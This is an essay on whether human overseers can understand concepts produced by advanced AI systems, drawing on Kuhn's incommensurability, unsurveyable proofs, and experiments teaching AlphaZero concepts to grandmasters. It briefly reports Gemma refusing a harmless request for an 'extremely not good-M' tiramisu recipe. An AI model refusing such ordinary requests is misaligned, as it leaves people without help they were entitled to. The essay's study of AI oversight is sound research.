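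One of the essay's examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing. You learn almost nothing by trying arrangements, because each failure rules out only one of them. But every domino covers one dark and one light square, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work. A computer could reach the same answer by working through the placements, without using the colours.

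Spelling out every concept in old terms is impractical for people because they have small working memories and lose track of long chains of reasoning. They instead put their effort into concepts that keep the remaining search short. As Asvin G. writes, "Human mathematics is concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak." A machine with far more computing power might leave the concepts out. Asvin G. imagines a 10,000-page formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is correct at every step and contains no reusable idea.

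Mathematicians have already had to accept proofs that combine ideas people can learn with checking too long for anyone to survey. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 configurations, which a computer then checked in over a thousand hours. A later proof reduced the number to 633. Asvin G. thinks mathematicians were unhappy because no human mind could survey the key step, not because they doubted the computer's accuracy. An overseer can learn how the reduction works but would learn no further ideas by following the checking.

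The curious inference limits how far a machine can go without concepts, since no computer could write out the first-order proof either. For problems like that, a machine needs the notion of an inductive set or something that does the same job, and that concept could then be taught to people. The worrying cases are arguments that are too long for a person but short enough for a machine, because there the machine has less reason to look for a concept. There could be many of these. A person who checked one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would get through about 29 million lines in a 40-year career. A computer that checks a million lines a second would get through as many in about half a minute.

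Machines may have less reason than people to form new concepts, but they still have some, because a concept that saves computation is useful to a machine too. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes its own conjectures, tries to prove them and adjusts to the results. The researchers gave it data about surfaces made of triangles, along with some linear algebra, to test whether it would rediscover homology, an algebraic way of counting the holes in a shape. They report that it did, within certain limits. This is some evidence that attempting proofs can lead a machine to concepts that people also find natural. But the researchers chose a problem where they already knew which concept would help, and they presented the data in a modern form that suits that concept.

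A result can be illegible for two reasons. It may depend on a concept that overseers haven't learned, in which case teaching them the concept would help, though how long that takes is an open question. Or it may be a huge computation with no organizing idea, in which case teaching won't help. The second kind of result isn't a conceptual advance, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that people can always make such advances legible, but overseers would still have to decide what to do with it.

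The Go-playing system AlphaGo is one of the cases in between. It learned which moves looked promising without adding any new terms to the game. Asvin G. calls this an implicit concept. It guides a search very effectively, but it can't pass from one mind to another as a definition can.

An overseer who can't follow a result may get some idea of how the system reached it by asking for answers to related problems. A system that solved the chessboard problem by working through placements would struggle on a board of a million squares, while one that relied on colour would answer immediately, because 500,000 squares of one colour can't pair off with 499,998 of the other. If a system answers many related questions this quickly, it probably has something worth trying to teach, even if nobody has yet put it into words.

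## Kuhn's incommensurability: when two vocabularies sort the world differently

Some new concepts compete with old ones because they re-sort things that people already have words for. Learning what an inductive set is doesn't change how anyone uses the words of arithmetic, but an overseer who adopted a competing concept would have to drop some familiar words or use them differently. It would then be unclear whether anyone could state the new idea in the old vocabulary, or compare it fairly with the ideas it competes with. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called this problem incommensurability and worked on it until his death in 1996. It bears on premise 2, that someone can put the case for an idea in terms overseers have or can acquire, and on premise 4, that anyone who gets through the case can tell a good one from a bad one.

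### From Aristotle's "motion" to a claim about translation

Kuhn met the problem as a graduate student in physics in the 1940s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. He was reading Aristotle's physics, and parts of it seemed too absurd for someone of Aristotle's ability to have written. The passages made sense once Kuhn stopped taking "motion" to mean change of place. Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change, so an acorn becoming an oak was in motion as much as a falling stone. Kuhn later concluded in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that when an old scientific text seems absurd, the reader has usually read modern meanings into a few of its words.

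In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn borrowed the term "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn claimed that scientific traditions on either side of a revolution similarly lack a common measure. They differ in their concepts, in the problems they treat as important and in what they accept as a solution. Kuhn also wrote that their members work in different worlds. Many critics took this to mean that scientists can't compare rival theories at all, and that choosing between them is therefore irrational.

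Kuhn denied both and spent decades narrowing the claim. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) put the original point more modestly, saying that the terms of one theory cannot *all* be defined in the vocabulary of the other. Translation fails only for a small group of connected terms. The rest keep their meanings and give the two sides enough common language to discuss their differences. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn meant this all along, though other philosophers find little sign of it in the 1962 book. Whatever Kuhn first intended, the later version is more plausible and the better test of premise 2.

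### Words that people have to learn together

Kuhn's main example is the Newtonian use of "force", "mass" and "weight". Students learn these words, almost without definitions, by watching someone who already knows them apply them to stretched springs and sliding blocks of ice, and by hearing laws of nature that contain the same unfamiliar words. So they learn the vocabulary and some physics at the same time.

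They can do this in more than one way. In the two described below, the teacher first shows how to measure force with a spring balance.

- The teacher presents Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, as a given. This fixes what "mass" means, and students can then discover the law of gravity by observation.
- The teacher presents the law of gravity as a given, which fixes "mass" through the pull between bodies. Students can then discover the second law by experiment.

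Students from either route will agree about every measurement. But suppose astronomers find the Moon straying from its predicted path. Students who began with the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, but they can't give up the second law without changing what they mean by "mass". For students who began with gravity, the law of gravity is the one fixed by the meaning of the word, and the second law is the one they can consider changing. Real students mix the routes, as Kuhn acknowledges, so they rarely divide this cleanly. Still, two overseers could learn an AI system's terms from different examples and pass the same tests of understanding. They might discover only when something went wrong that they disagreed about which parts of the framework could be revised.

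### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

In later work Kuhn concentrated on kind terms, which are names for sorts of things, such as "dog" or "gold". His no-overlap principle is that two kind terms can't apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other, so a dog can be a mammal but not a cat. In *Road since Structure*, Kuhn mentions the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young. People who meet such a creature have to redesign part of their classification rather than just add a word to it.

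Astronomers did something similar when they moved from Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, to Copernicus's, with the sun there.

| Body | For Ptolemy | For Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | planet | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite of the Earth |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |
| Mars | planet | planet |

For a Copernican, "planets orbit the sun" is true. In Ptolemy's vocabulary the sun is a planet, so the same sentence implies that the sun orbits itself. A Ptolemaic astronomer would probably have thought the speaker was confused, but the speaker was using "planet" for a different set of bodies.

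Kuhn accepts that historians use the obvious remedy of having two words, "planet-P" and "planet-C", but says they have to keep the two vocabularies apart and always know which one they are using. This is because kind terms carry expectations. Anyone who calls Mars a planet-P expects it to circle the Earth, not the sun as a planet-C would, so nobody can use both words in earnest to predict where Mars will be.

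The no-overlap principle is too strict as Kuhn stated it. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points out that kinds overlap throughout science. The periodic table sorts elements into families and also into metals, semimetals and nonmetals. Nitrogen and bismuth are in the same family, but nitrogen is a nonmetal and bismuth is a metal. Some mammals are carnivores, and some carnivores aren't mammals. Chemists and biologists use these kinds together without trouble because the expectations that go with them are compatible.

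So the trouble with "planet" comes from conflicting expectations, and overlap alone is harmless. If an AI system introduces a concept that cuts across familiar ones but doesn't conflict with them, overseers can add it to what they know. They need a second vocabulary only when the new and old concepts lead to incompatible predictions about the same things.

### Priestley's air and Lavoisier's

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. On this view, a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He concluded that the gas contained very little phlogiston and so could absorb much more, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier called it oxygen and argued that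 burning things take it in, and that the candle goes out because it has used up the oxygen.

Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" can be translated in two ways, but neither works in every sentence. A translator might replace it with "oxygen". That works for "a mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air", which is true either way. But "dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston" becomes "oxygen is air that has lost its phlogiston", which turns something Priestley thought obvious into something Lavoisier thought false. The translator could instead spell the term out as "air without the substance that burning things give off". But there is no such substance, so the phrase doesn't single out oxygen, and the sentence about the mouse no longer conveys what Priestley had found.

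In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed matching such terms one use at a time (cited in Sankey 1991, *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*). When Priestley described what happened to the mouse, "dephlogisticated air" referred to the gas in the jar, which was oxygen. When he explained what the gas was made of, the phrase may have referred to nothing. A modern chemist can then say which of Priestley's claims were true, even without a single modern phrase that means the same as "dephlogisticated air". Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, goes further, arguing that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can count as referring to real things.

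A more general version of this reply comes from the causal theory of reference. On this theory, "gold" refers to whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples that people first called gold. Ancient and modern metalworkers could therefore talk about the same metal while believing very different things about it. Kuhn agreed that the theory comes very close to working for "gold". It works less well for "water", because chemists in 1750 treated being liquid as essential to water, whereas "H₂O" also covers ice and steam. McDowell quotes Kuhn as saying that the theory can be used to trace individual bodies, such as the sun and Jupiter, through the Copernican revolution, but not the kind "planet".

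Matching references shows that people can compare theories they can't translate, as Sankey accepts. Overseers could also use this method, asking what a new term refers to each time it is used and checking the claims that can be reduced to something observable. They could test Priestley's sentence about the mouse without settling whether phlogiston exists. However, the method requires something observable to point at, such as a jar, and a new framework in philosophy may not offer that.

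### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different ways of seeing the world made little sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) begins with a language that nobody could translate into ours at all. An observer who takes some noises to be speech has to suppose that they express beliefs, but can't identify those beliefs without knowing what the words mean, or work out what the words mean without some idea of the beliefs. The observer can only proceed by assuming that the speakers are right about most things and matching their sentences to the circumstances in which they accept them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Successful matching is already translation, so an observer who can never translate the noises has no grounds for saying that they express a different view of the world.

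Davidson considers a case that might seem to show that some languages are untranslatable, in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how the English speakers know that the Saturnians are translating anything. If a Saturnian appears to say so, perhaps the English speakers have misunderstood Saturnian. Overseers who ask one AI system to explain another's concepts are in much the same position. The explanation may be accurate, but reading well in English is very weak evidence of that.

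Davidson's argument seems too hasty when applied to machines. If two AI systems exchanged messages that nobody could translate and then built a working engine together, their success would be good evidence that the messages meant something. Overseers still wouldn't know what the messages meant.

The argument has much less force against the later Kuhn, because Davidson concedes that a local breakdown in translation is intelligible if most of the surrounding language translates well. That is roughly what Kuhn claims about "planet" and "mass". Davidson also teases Kuhn for describing the world before a revolution so well in post-revolutionary language. Sankey replies that the specialised vocabularies of rival theories sit inside a shared natural language. A historian can use everyday English to teach readers Ptolemy's "planet", and to explain why Copernicans have no equivalent, without translating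 one astronomer's terms into the other's.

Davidson's better point against Kuhn is that nothing forces an interpreter to treat a disagreement as a difference in concepts rather than beliefs. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, another kind of two-masted boat, you conclude that the friend uses "yawl" differently. In less clear cases, you could explain the disagreement either way. The choice matters to an overseer, who should learn the new meaning if an AI system is using a familiar word differently, but ask for evidence if the system is using the word in its usual sense to make a surprising claim.

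### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn distinguished understanding from translating in reply to the charge that he claimed to understand the untranslatable. He held that a speaker of one language can come to understand anything people can say in another "with sufficient imagination and effort". The speaker does this by learning the other language, and may become bilingual yet still be unable to translate.

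Sankey defends the distinction between translating a language and understanding it. Translation is a relation between two languages, one of which must have the resources to express what people say in the other, while understanding is a relation between a person and one language. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and fully bilingual adults don't keep converting one language into the other.

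One objection to incommensurability is that anything a person can think, they can say in any language, so anyone who understands a new framework could express it in English. Sankey concedes this, but only because English can add new words without limit, including all those of the new framework. But the vocabulary of a particular theory can't grow without limit, because it can't include names for things that couldn't exist if the theory were true. For example, Ptolemaic astronomy can't adopt the Copernican meaning of "planet" and remain Ptolemaic.

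The principle of charity raises a further difficulty, because a learner who has to assume that most of what a speaker says is true can hardly use the same lessons to find out whether it is. Sankey answers that learning a theory's language requires only the weaker assumption that the speaker's beliefs are rational, given the evidence and ideas available to them. He notes that most past theories turned out to be false, and a student of phlogiston chemistry can follow Priestley without believing in phlogiston. An overseer can likewise learn an AI system's terms while leaving open whether its claims are correct. But even the weaker assumption requires that the speaker is saying what it thinks, which an overseer may have reason to doubt.

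Premise 2 is therefore consistent with Kuhn's later work, but only because it includes the words "or can acquire". For some advances, nobody can make the case in the overseers' existing vocabulary, so somebody has to become fluent in the new one. Kuhn's view counts against the quick reading of "always" but is compatible with the trained and eventual readings.

The people who learn both vocabularies will then have to report to colleagues who haven't. Kuhn compared this to translating literature, where no available sentence captures everything in the original and the translator has to choose what to preserve. A board deciding whether to approve an AI system's framework would be reading a similar translation, and would have to trust the translator's choices about what to leave out.

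### When the standards change as well

An overseer who is bilingual in the two vocabularies can state both frameworks and work out what follows from each, but still has to choose between them. Philosophers now distinguish taxonomic incommensurability, in which terms like "planet" sort things differently in each vocabulary, from methodological incommensurability, in which the two sides lack shared standards for settling which theory is better. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as qualities that scientists look for in a theory. He thought these values guide the choice without dictating it, because scientists can reasonably weigh them differently.

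Small differences in how overseers weight a framework's qualities can reverse a decision. Suppose two overseers both give a new framework 9 for scope and 5 for accuracy, and the old one 6 and 7. If one counts both qualities equally, she prefers the new framework by 14 to 13. If the other counts accuracy double, he prefers the old one by 20 to 19. Neither has misunderstood anything, so explaining the frameworks further may not lead them to agree.

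Revolutions can also change which questions a theory has to answer. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because they expected any account of mechanics to explain how bodies attract one another across empty space, and his didn't. Once his theory was accepted, physicists stopped regarding this as a legitimate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, general relativity later answered it, so the critics were right that the question was worth asking, though wrong to reject the theory.

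Chemists had a similar choice between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's. The phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another, since they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory couldn't explain this, but it was better at explaining weights. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that Kitcher sees no clear difference at first in how well the two theories fitted the evidence, but thinks that the phlogiston theory couldn't account for new findings in the 1780s, especially about weights. If Kitcher is right, differences in standards can delay agreement without preventing it, because evidence builds up for one theory until hardly any reasonable weighting of the standards favours the other.

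Methodological incommensurability is the harder problem for an overseer, because learning the new vocabulary doesn't solve it. A tutor can test whether someone understands a concept by asking them to apply it to a new case, but no similar test shows whether they have given simplicity the right weight. The framework may also come with its own standards. For example, an old question may make no sense under it. Overseers who insist on an answer will judge the framework worse for not giving one. If they agree to drop the question, they have already accepted much of what they were supposed to judge.

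Overseers could get partly around this by testing whether the framework solves some problems they cared about before they heard of it, which gives them a standard the AI system didn't supply. But this test would count against ideas that are slow to prove their worth. In the sciences, predictions and measurements help limit disagreement about standards. Philosophy has far fewer of both, so premise 4 is weakest in the fields where overseers would depend on it most.

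### Revolutions that take months

Carter applies Kuhn's picture to AI-made science. Past scientific revolutions took generations, but Carter thinks AI systems could complete one in years or months. Groups of AI scientists might develop their own concepts and conventions faster than people could follow. Discoveries could then be "stranded" because no human institution could interpret them well enough to use them. Carter's main remedy is a "translation layer", software that makes AI findings legible to human researchers.

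If Kuhn is right, no exact translation would exist in the cases that matter most, so the layer couldn't produce one. It might still teach people the new terms, which would be more useful but take longer. Copernicans could wait for students to grow up with the new vocabulary, but AI systems that replaced their framework every few months would outrun the people learning it, just as they would outrun specialists checking a chain of advances. Carter also suggests tracking how the concepts of AI research communities change over time. This seems more promising, since a person who follows a vocabulary as it changes has only a little to learn at each step.

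In 2022, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh suggested that powerful machines might lead mathematicians to rewrite their language and concepts so completely that a present-day mathematician and one from the near future would be "almost mutually unintelligible, at least without a great effort" (quoted in Gamburd 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*). His qualification about effort puts him close to the later Kuhn, who also thought people could cross such a barrier if they worked hard enough.

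AI assistance doesn't always create such a barrier. Gamburd describes how Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster recently made an advance on the equations of fluid flow with machine help. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Tao already knew the field's vocabulary, and the new work evidently still used it.

### A missing concept that makes known ones clash

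Before overseers can learn a new vocabulary, they need to notice that their own is inadequate. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect this. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, expecting one to rise whenever the other falls. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The two familiar concepts seem inconsistent because the traveller lacks the concept of depth on a round Earth.

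The researchers test for this by giving each pair of concepts a plus sign if the two tend to rise together and a minus sign if one tends to fall as the other rises. Three concepts are "frustrated" if the product of their three signs is negative. In the traveller's case, one distance tends to fall as the other rises, and depth tends to fall as either distance rises, so all three signs are minus and their product is negative. All three relationships can hold at once, so frustration defies what people would expect but is not a logical contradiction.

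They tried the idea on a model that had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The model first scored each headline for positive and negative sentiment, then had to answer using only those two scores. The missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which tends to rise with both. The researchers compared the model's two concepts with features they had extracted, without human labels, from the internal activity of a language model. They found frustration, which fell when they trained a second model that also had the concept of intensity. The second model also represented the original two concepts differently. The same thing happened when they trained models to tell pictures of gulls from terns.

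Both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also chose the missing concept themselves and already had a word for it, so the experiments don't show that the method would lead to a concept nobody had thought of. In simulations, frustration made models restricted to known concepts less accurate, but an unrestricted model did about equally well whether the missing concept clashed or agreed with the known ones. This plausibly describes an overseer who judges an AI system's work using too few concepts, but it falls short of a Kuhnian revolution. The traveller who learns about depth can keep measuring the distance to each pole as before, whereas astronomers who followed Copernicus had to stop calling the sun a planet.

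### Human beings on both sides

Every vocabulary that Kuhn studied belonged to human beings. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers saw the same sky with the same sort of eyes and shared most of their everyday language. Kuhn's account of learning depends on what people have in common more than he makes explicit. A student can learn "force" from a few examples only by generalising from them in roughly the way the teacher does. An AI system might group cases by similarities that people don't notice, and a few examples would then not show a human student how to apply its terms.

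AI systems have some advantages over Aristotle as teachers. Kuhn had to work out what Aristotle meant by "motion" from books, whereas an AI system can answer questions, supply as many new examples as the student wants and correct mistakes. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so overseers would share much more everyday language with it than Davidson's English speakers did with the Plutonians.

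Kuhn's cases show that people can learn vocabularies very different from their own. But other people had invented each of those vocabularies and used it fluently, so it was certain from the start that a human mind could master it. Kuhn's cases therefore don't rule out that some concepts only a machine has ever used are beyond human minds.

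## Machine concepts without human words, and attempts to teach them

In chess, researchers can look for concepts that only a machine has used. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its training used no human games, and nobody gave it words for what it learned. If its play depends on ideas that no person has had, the best human players seem the most likely to learn them.

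*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) gave some grounds for optimism. It reported that many familiar human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's network, so people and a self-taught machine had reached some of the same ideas separately. However, a search limited to known concepts cannot find new ones. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. They published fuller results in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

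### Finding a concept that nobody has named

When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a long list of numbers called activations. In one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied, the list has 16,384 numbers. The researchers represented a concept as another list of the same length, with most of its entries at or near zero. To score how strongly a position shows the concept, you multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add up the results. With lists of three numbers, the concept (0, 1, −1) gives a score of 4 to a position with activations (2, 5, 1), because 5 − 1 = 4. It gives −3 to a position with activations (3, 1, 4). Geometrically, the concept is a direction, and the score measures how far a position's activations lie along it.

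Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers relied on AlphaZero's own choices. Before it moves, the program searches through many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers assumed that some concept lay behind the choice, and looked for a list *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation, *z*⁻ for those along a worse one, and the dot for multiplying and adding as before. Some plans work by preventing something, and for these they reversed the inequality. They searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because a disagreement at that stage probably involves something difficult. According to Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis, there were 3,974 such positions.

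This produced many candidates that were useless for the purpose, either because people already had the concept or because it fitted only one position. The researchers therefore used two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same best move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. In the cases they report, the student learned much faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it reached a level that would have taken at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary training.

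The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found which directions each set used. AlphaZero's games used more independent directions, 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This is a reasonable test of whether an idea turns up in human play, but people may know ideas they rarely get to use.

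The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

### The concepts that the grandmasters never saw

Schut and colleagues do not break down the 97.6% of candidates they rejected, and many may have been the familiar or single-position ones, so the figure does not show that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. But the filter would also have rejected a real concept that another network could not learn from examples. Such concepts are the best test of whether people can learn any idea a machine has, and the study removed them before any person could try.

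Filtering made sense because the researchers wanted to show that people could learn something new from AlphaZero, and they had only a few hours of the grandmasters' time. But because of the filtering, a good result for the grandmasters would show that some machine concepts are teachable while giving almost no evidence of what proportion are. It also would not bear on the conjecture that some machine concepts are alien, meaning that nobody can effectively put them in human terms.

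The method had already narrowed the set of concepts before this step, because it finds only those that the network represents as a single direction. The researchers accept that they may have missed concepts represented in more complicated ways. The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same kind of network and training, so a concept it learned easily could still be very hard for a person.

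### Four grandmasters

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. The researchers reported the scores anonymously and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

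| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. All four improved, but together they still missed more than half. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

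Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error indicates how far chance alone could easily have moved the average, and 0.12 looks too small. If eight rises, three ties and two falls add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published figures. This is still fair evidence that the grandmasters improved, but it is much weaker than it appears.

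It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Someone who has just watched AlphaZero reject a dozen natural moves in favour of strange ones may start looking for strange moves everywhere, and score better without having learned any particular concept. In the thesis, Schut acknowledges that the study had no control for this, such as puzzles based on a concept the grandmaster hadn't studied. Schut doubts that the effect was large, since top players already work with chess programs much of the time, and adds that the habit would be worth learning anyway. That is true for a chess player, but higher scores that came from such a habit wouldn't show that people can acquire a machine's concepts.

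One of the puzzles shows what the new ideas were like. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further on, where the opponent could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around the opponent's king, which makes up for the apparent loss of time. White can then give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses without that weakness. The grandmaster, who called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculation, solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

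Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the novelty was in how AlphaZero combined these ideas and when it applied them. This makes the concept easier to learn than one with no familiar parts. Even so, the researchers concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles illustrating the concept have in common, and they warn that their own descriptions may leave something out.

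To get closer to a description, they measured which human chess concepts tend to appear in the same positions as each machine concept. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, by relating it to cosiness, fun and warmth. The concept behind the bishop puzzle was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the network contained 180,609 links, 29% of all those possible, and a learner can't do much with a concept that is linked to so many others.

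So the grandmasters may have acquired a skill that neither they nor the researchers could define. It resembles what Asvin G. calls an implicit concept, except that this one seems to have passed, at least partly, from a machine to a person through examples. A grandmaster could presumably teach it to a student the same way.

Legibility also requires that an overseer can judge whether the case for an idea holds. The grandmasters could check some of AlphaZero's calculations, but the study used AlphaZero's choices as the answer key and never tested whether the grandmasters could reject a bad concept. Researchers could test this by adding some puzzles in which the supposed solution was a plausible but inferior move and seeing whether the players objected.

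### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

An institution that relies on a machine's idea also needs people who still understand it after the first learners leave. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 1,155 people recruited online and a much simpler game.

The players made ten moves through a network of positions joined by links. Each link had a value between −50 and 400 points, and players could see only the links leading out of their current position. Taking the best available link every time could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. But players could reach the links worth 400 only after accepting three losses of 50. Taking those losses in the first three moves left seven moves worth 400 each, for a total of 2,650. People dislike losses, so the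 researchers expected few to find this strategy. A small learning program found it after about five minutes of training.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They then played new networks, and the next generation could learn from those games.

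Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, some people in the next generation learned it. In nine of those populations, people were still using it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had learned directly from a machine. Between 30% and 50% of people in the populations with machines described the strategy when the researchers asked how they had played, so many understood it rather than just copying moves.

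Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to pass on and recognisably better than what they already do. In their pilot studies, which support the first two conditions, people found simple strategies without help from machines and failed to learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves.

The evidence for the third condition comes only from a computer simulation, because everyone in the experiment saw the scores. In the simulation, machines made a lasting difference when learners copied the highest scorer they could see, but not when they copied someone at random. A rough calculation shows why, assuming that three of eight players know the strategy and that anyone who copies one of them has a 90% chance of learning it.

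- If learners copy at random, 34% of the next generation will know the strategy, and after four generations the share will be down to 25%.
- If learners see five of the eight players and copy the best, 55 times in 56 they will see at least one who knows it. About 88% of the next generation will then learn it, and the share will stay near 90%.

The strategy in this experiment was hard to discover but very easy to explain. Anyone who hears "accept some losses early to reach the big rewards" can see how it might work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can adopt ideas they would rarely have found on their own, but it has little bearing on ideas that are hard to put into words. The researchers contrast Go, where people have taken up ideas from machines, with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes extremely well but hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions about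 them.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose systematically inventing words for machine concepts that have no human name. They assume that people and machines categorize the world differently, even where the two seem to share a concept. For example, a language model's notion of a good answer may differ from ours in ways that the word "good" conceals. Calling the model's notion "good-M" would remind people that they still have to find out what it means.

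The title makes a stronger claim than the argument supports. In response to the objection that existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, though perhaps at great length. They argue that such long descriptions are impractical. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would communicate badly, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, and mathematicians introduce definitions for the same reason, but it doesn't show that there are concepts ordinary language can't express.

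They tried the idea on Gemma, one of Google's language models. They had Gemma write several answers to each request and rate them, then paired the answer it rated highest with the one it rated lowest. They added a new word, "good-M", to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until asking for a "good-M" answer made Gemma more likely to give answers like the ones it had rated highest. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent.

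When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good-M", Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good-M", it refused, apparently because it tends to rate refusals badly. Nobody had trained it on the negative phrase, so the new word combined with ordinary English to some extent. But the effect was small: Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2.

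Gemma was also the only judge, and no people tried to learn the word. The experiment shows that researchers can attach a label to something in a model and use the label to steer the model. This is a bit like naming an insect, which lets people talk about it before they know anything else about it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it.

### Predicting the concept on new cases

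Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest testing whether a person has learned what "good-M" means by asking them to apply it to cases they haven't seen. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which a language model teaches a person, keeping track of what the learner knows and adapting its explanations. After the lesson, the learner predicts which new answers the model would call good, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual ratings.

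The test needs well-chosen cases. If the concept applies to 18 cases out of 20, a learner who knows nothing can score 90% by always answering yes. If it applies to 10, a learner who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. The cases should also distinguish the concept from others that a learner might mistake for it. A learner who believes that Gemma gives flowery language high ratings may predict its ratings well until they see a flowery answer that it rates low.

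AlphaZero's concepts would suit this test, because a researcher can calculate how strongly a new position and its continuation show a given concept. The grandmasters had the harder task of choosing the best move. Schut and colleagues noticed that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played another, which counted as a failure. A prediction test might have shown that they had learned more than their scores suggest. When researchers can't look up the right answer, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring whether the lesson helps with another task, such as raising a chess player's rating.

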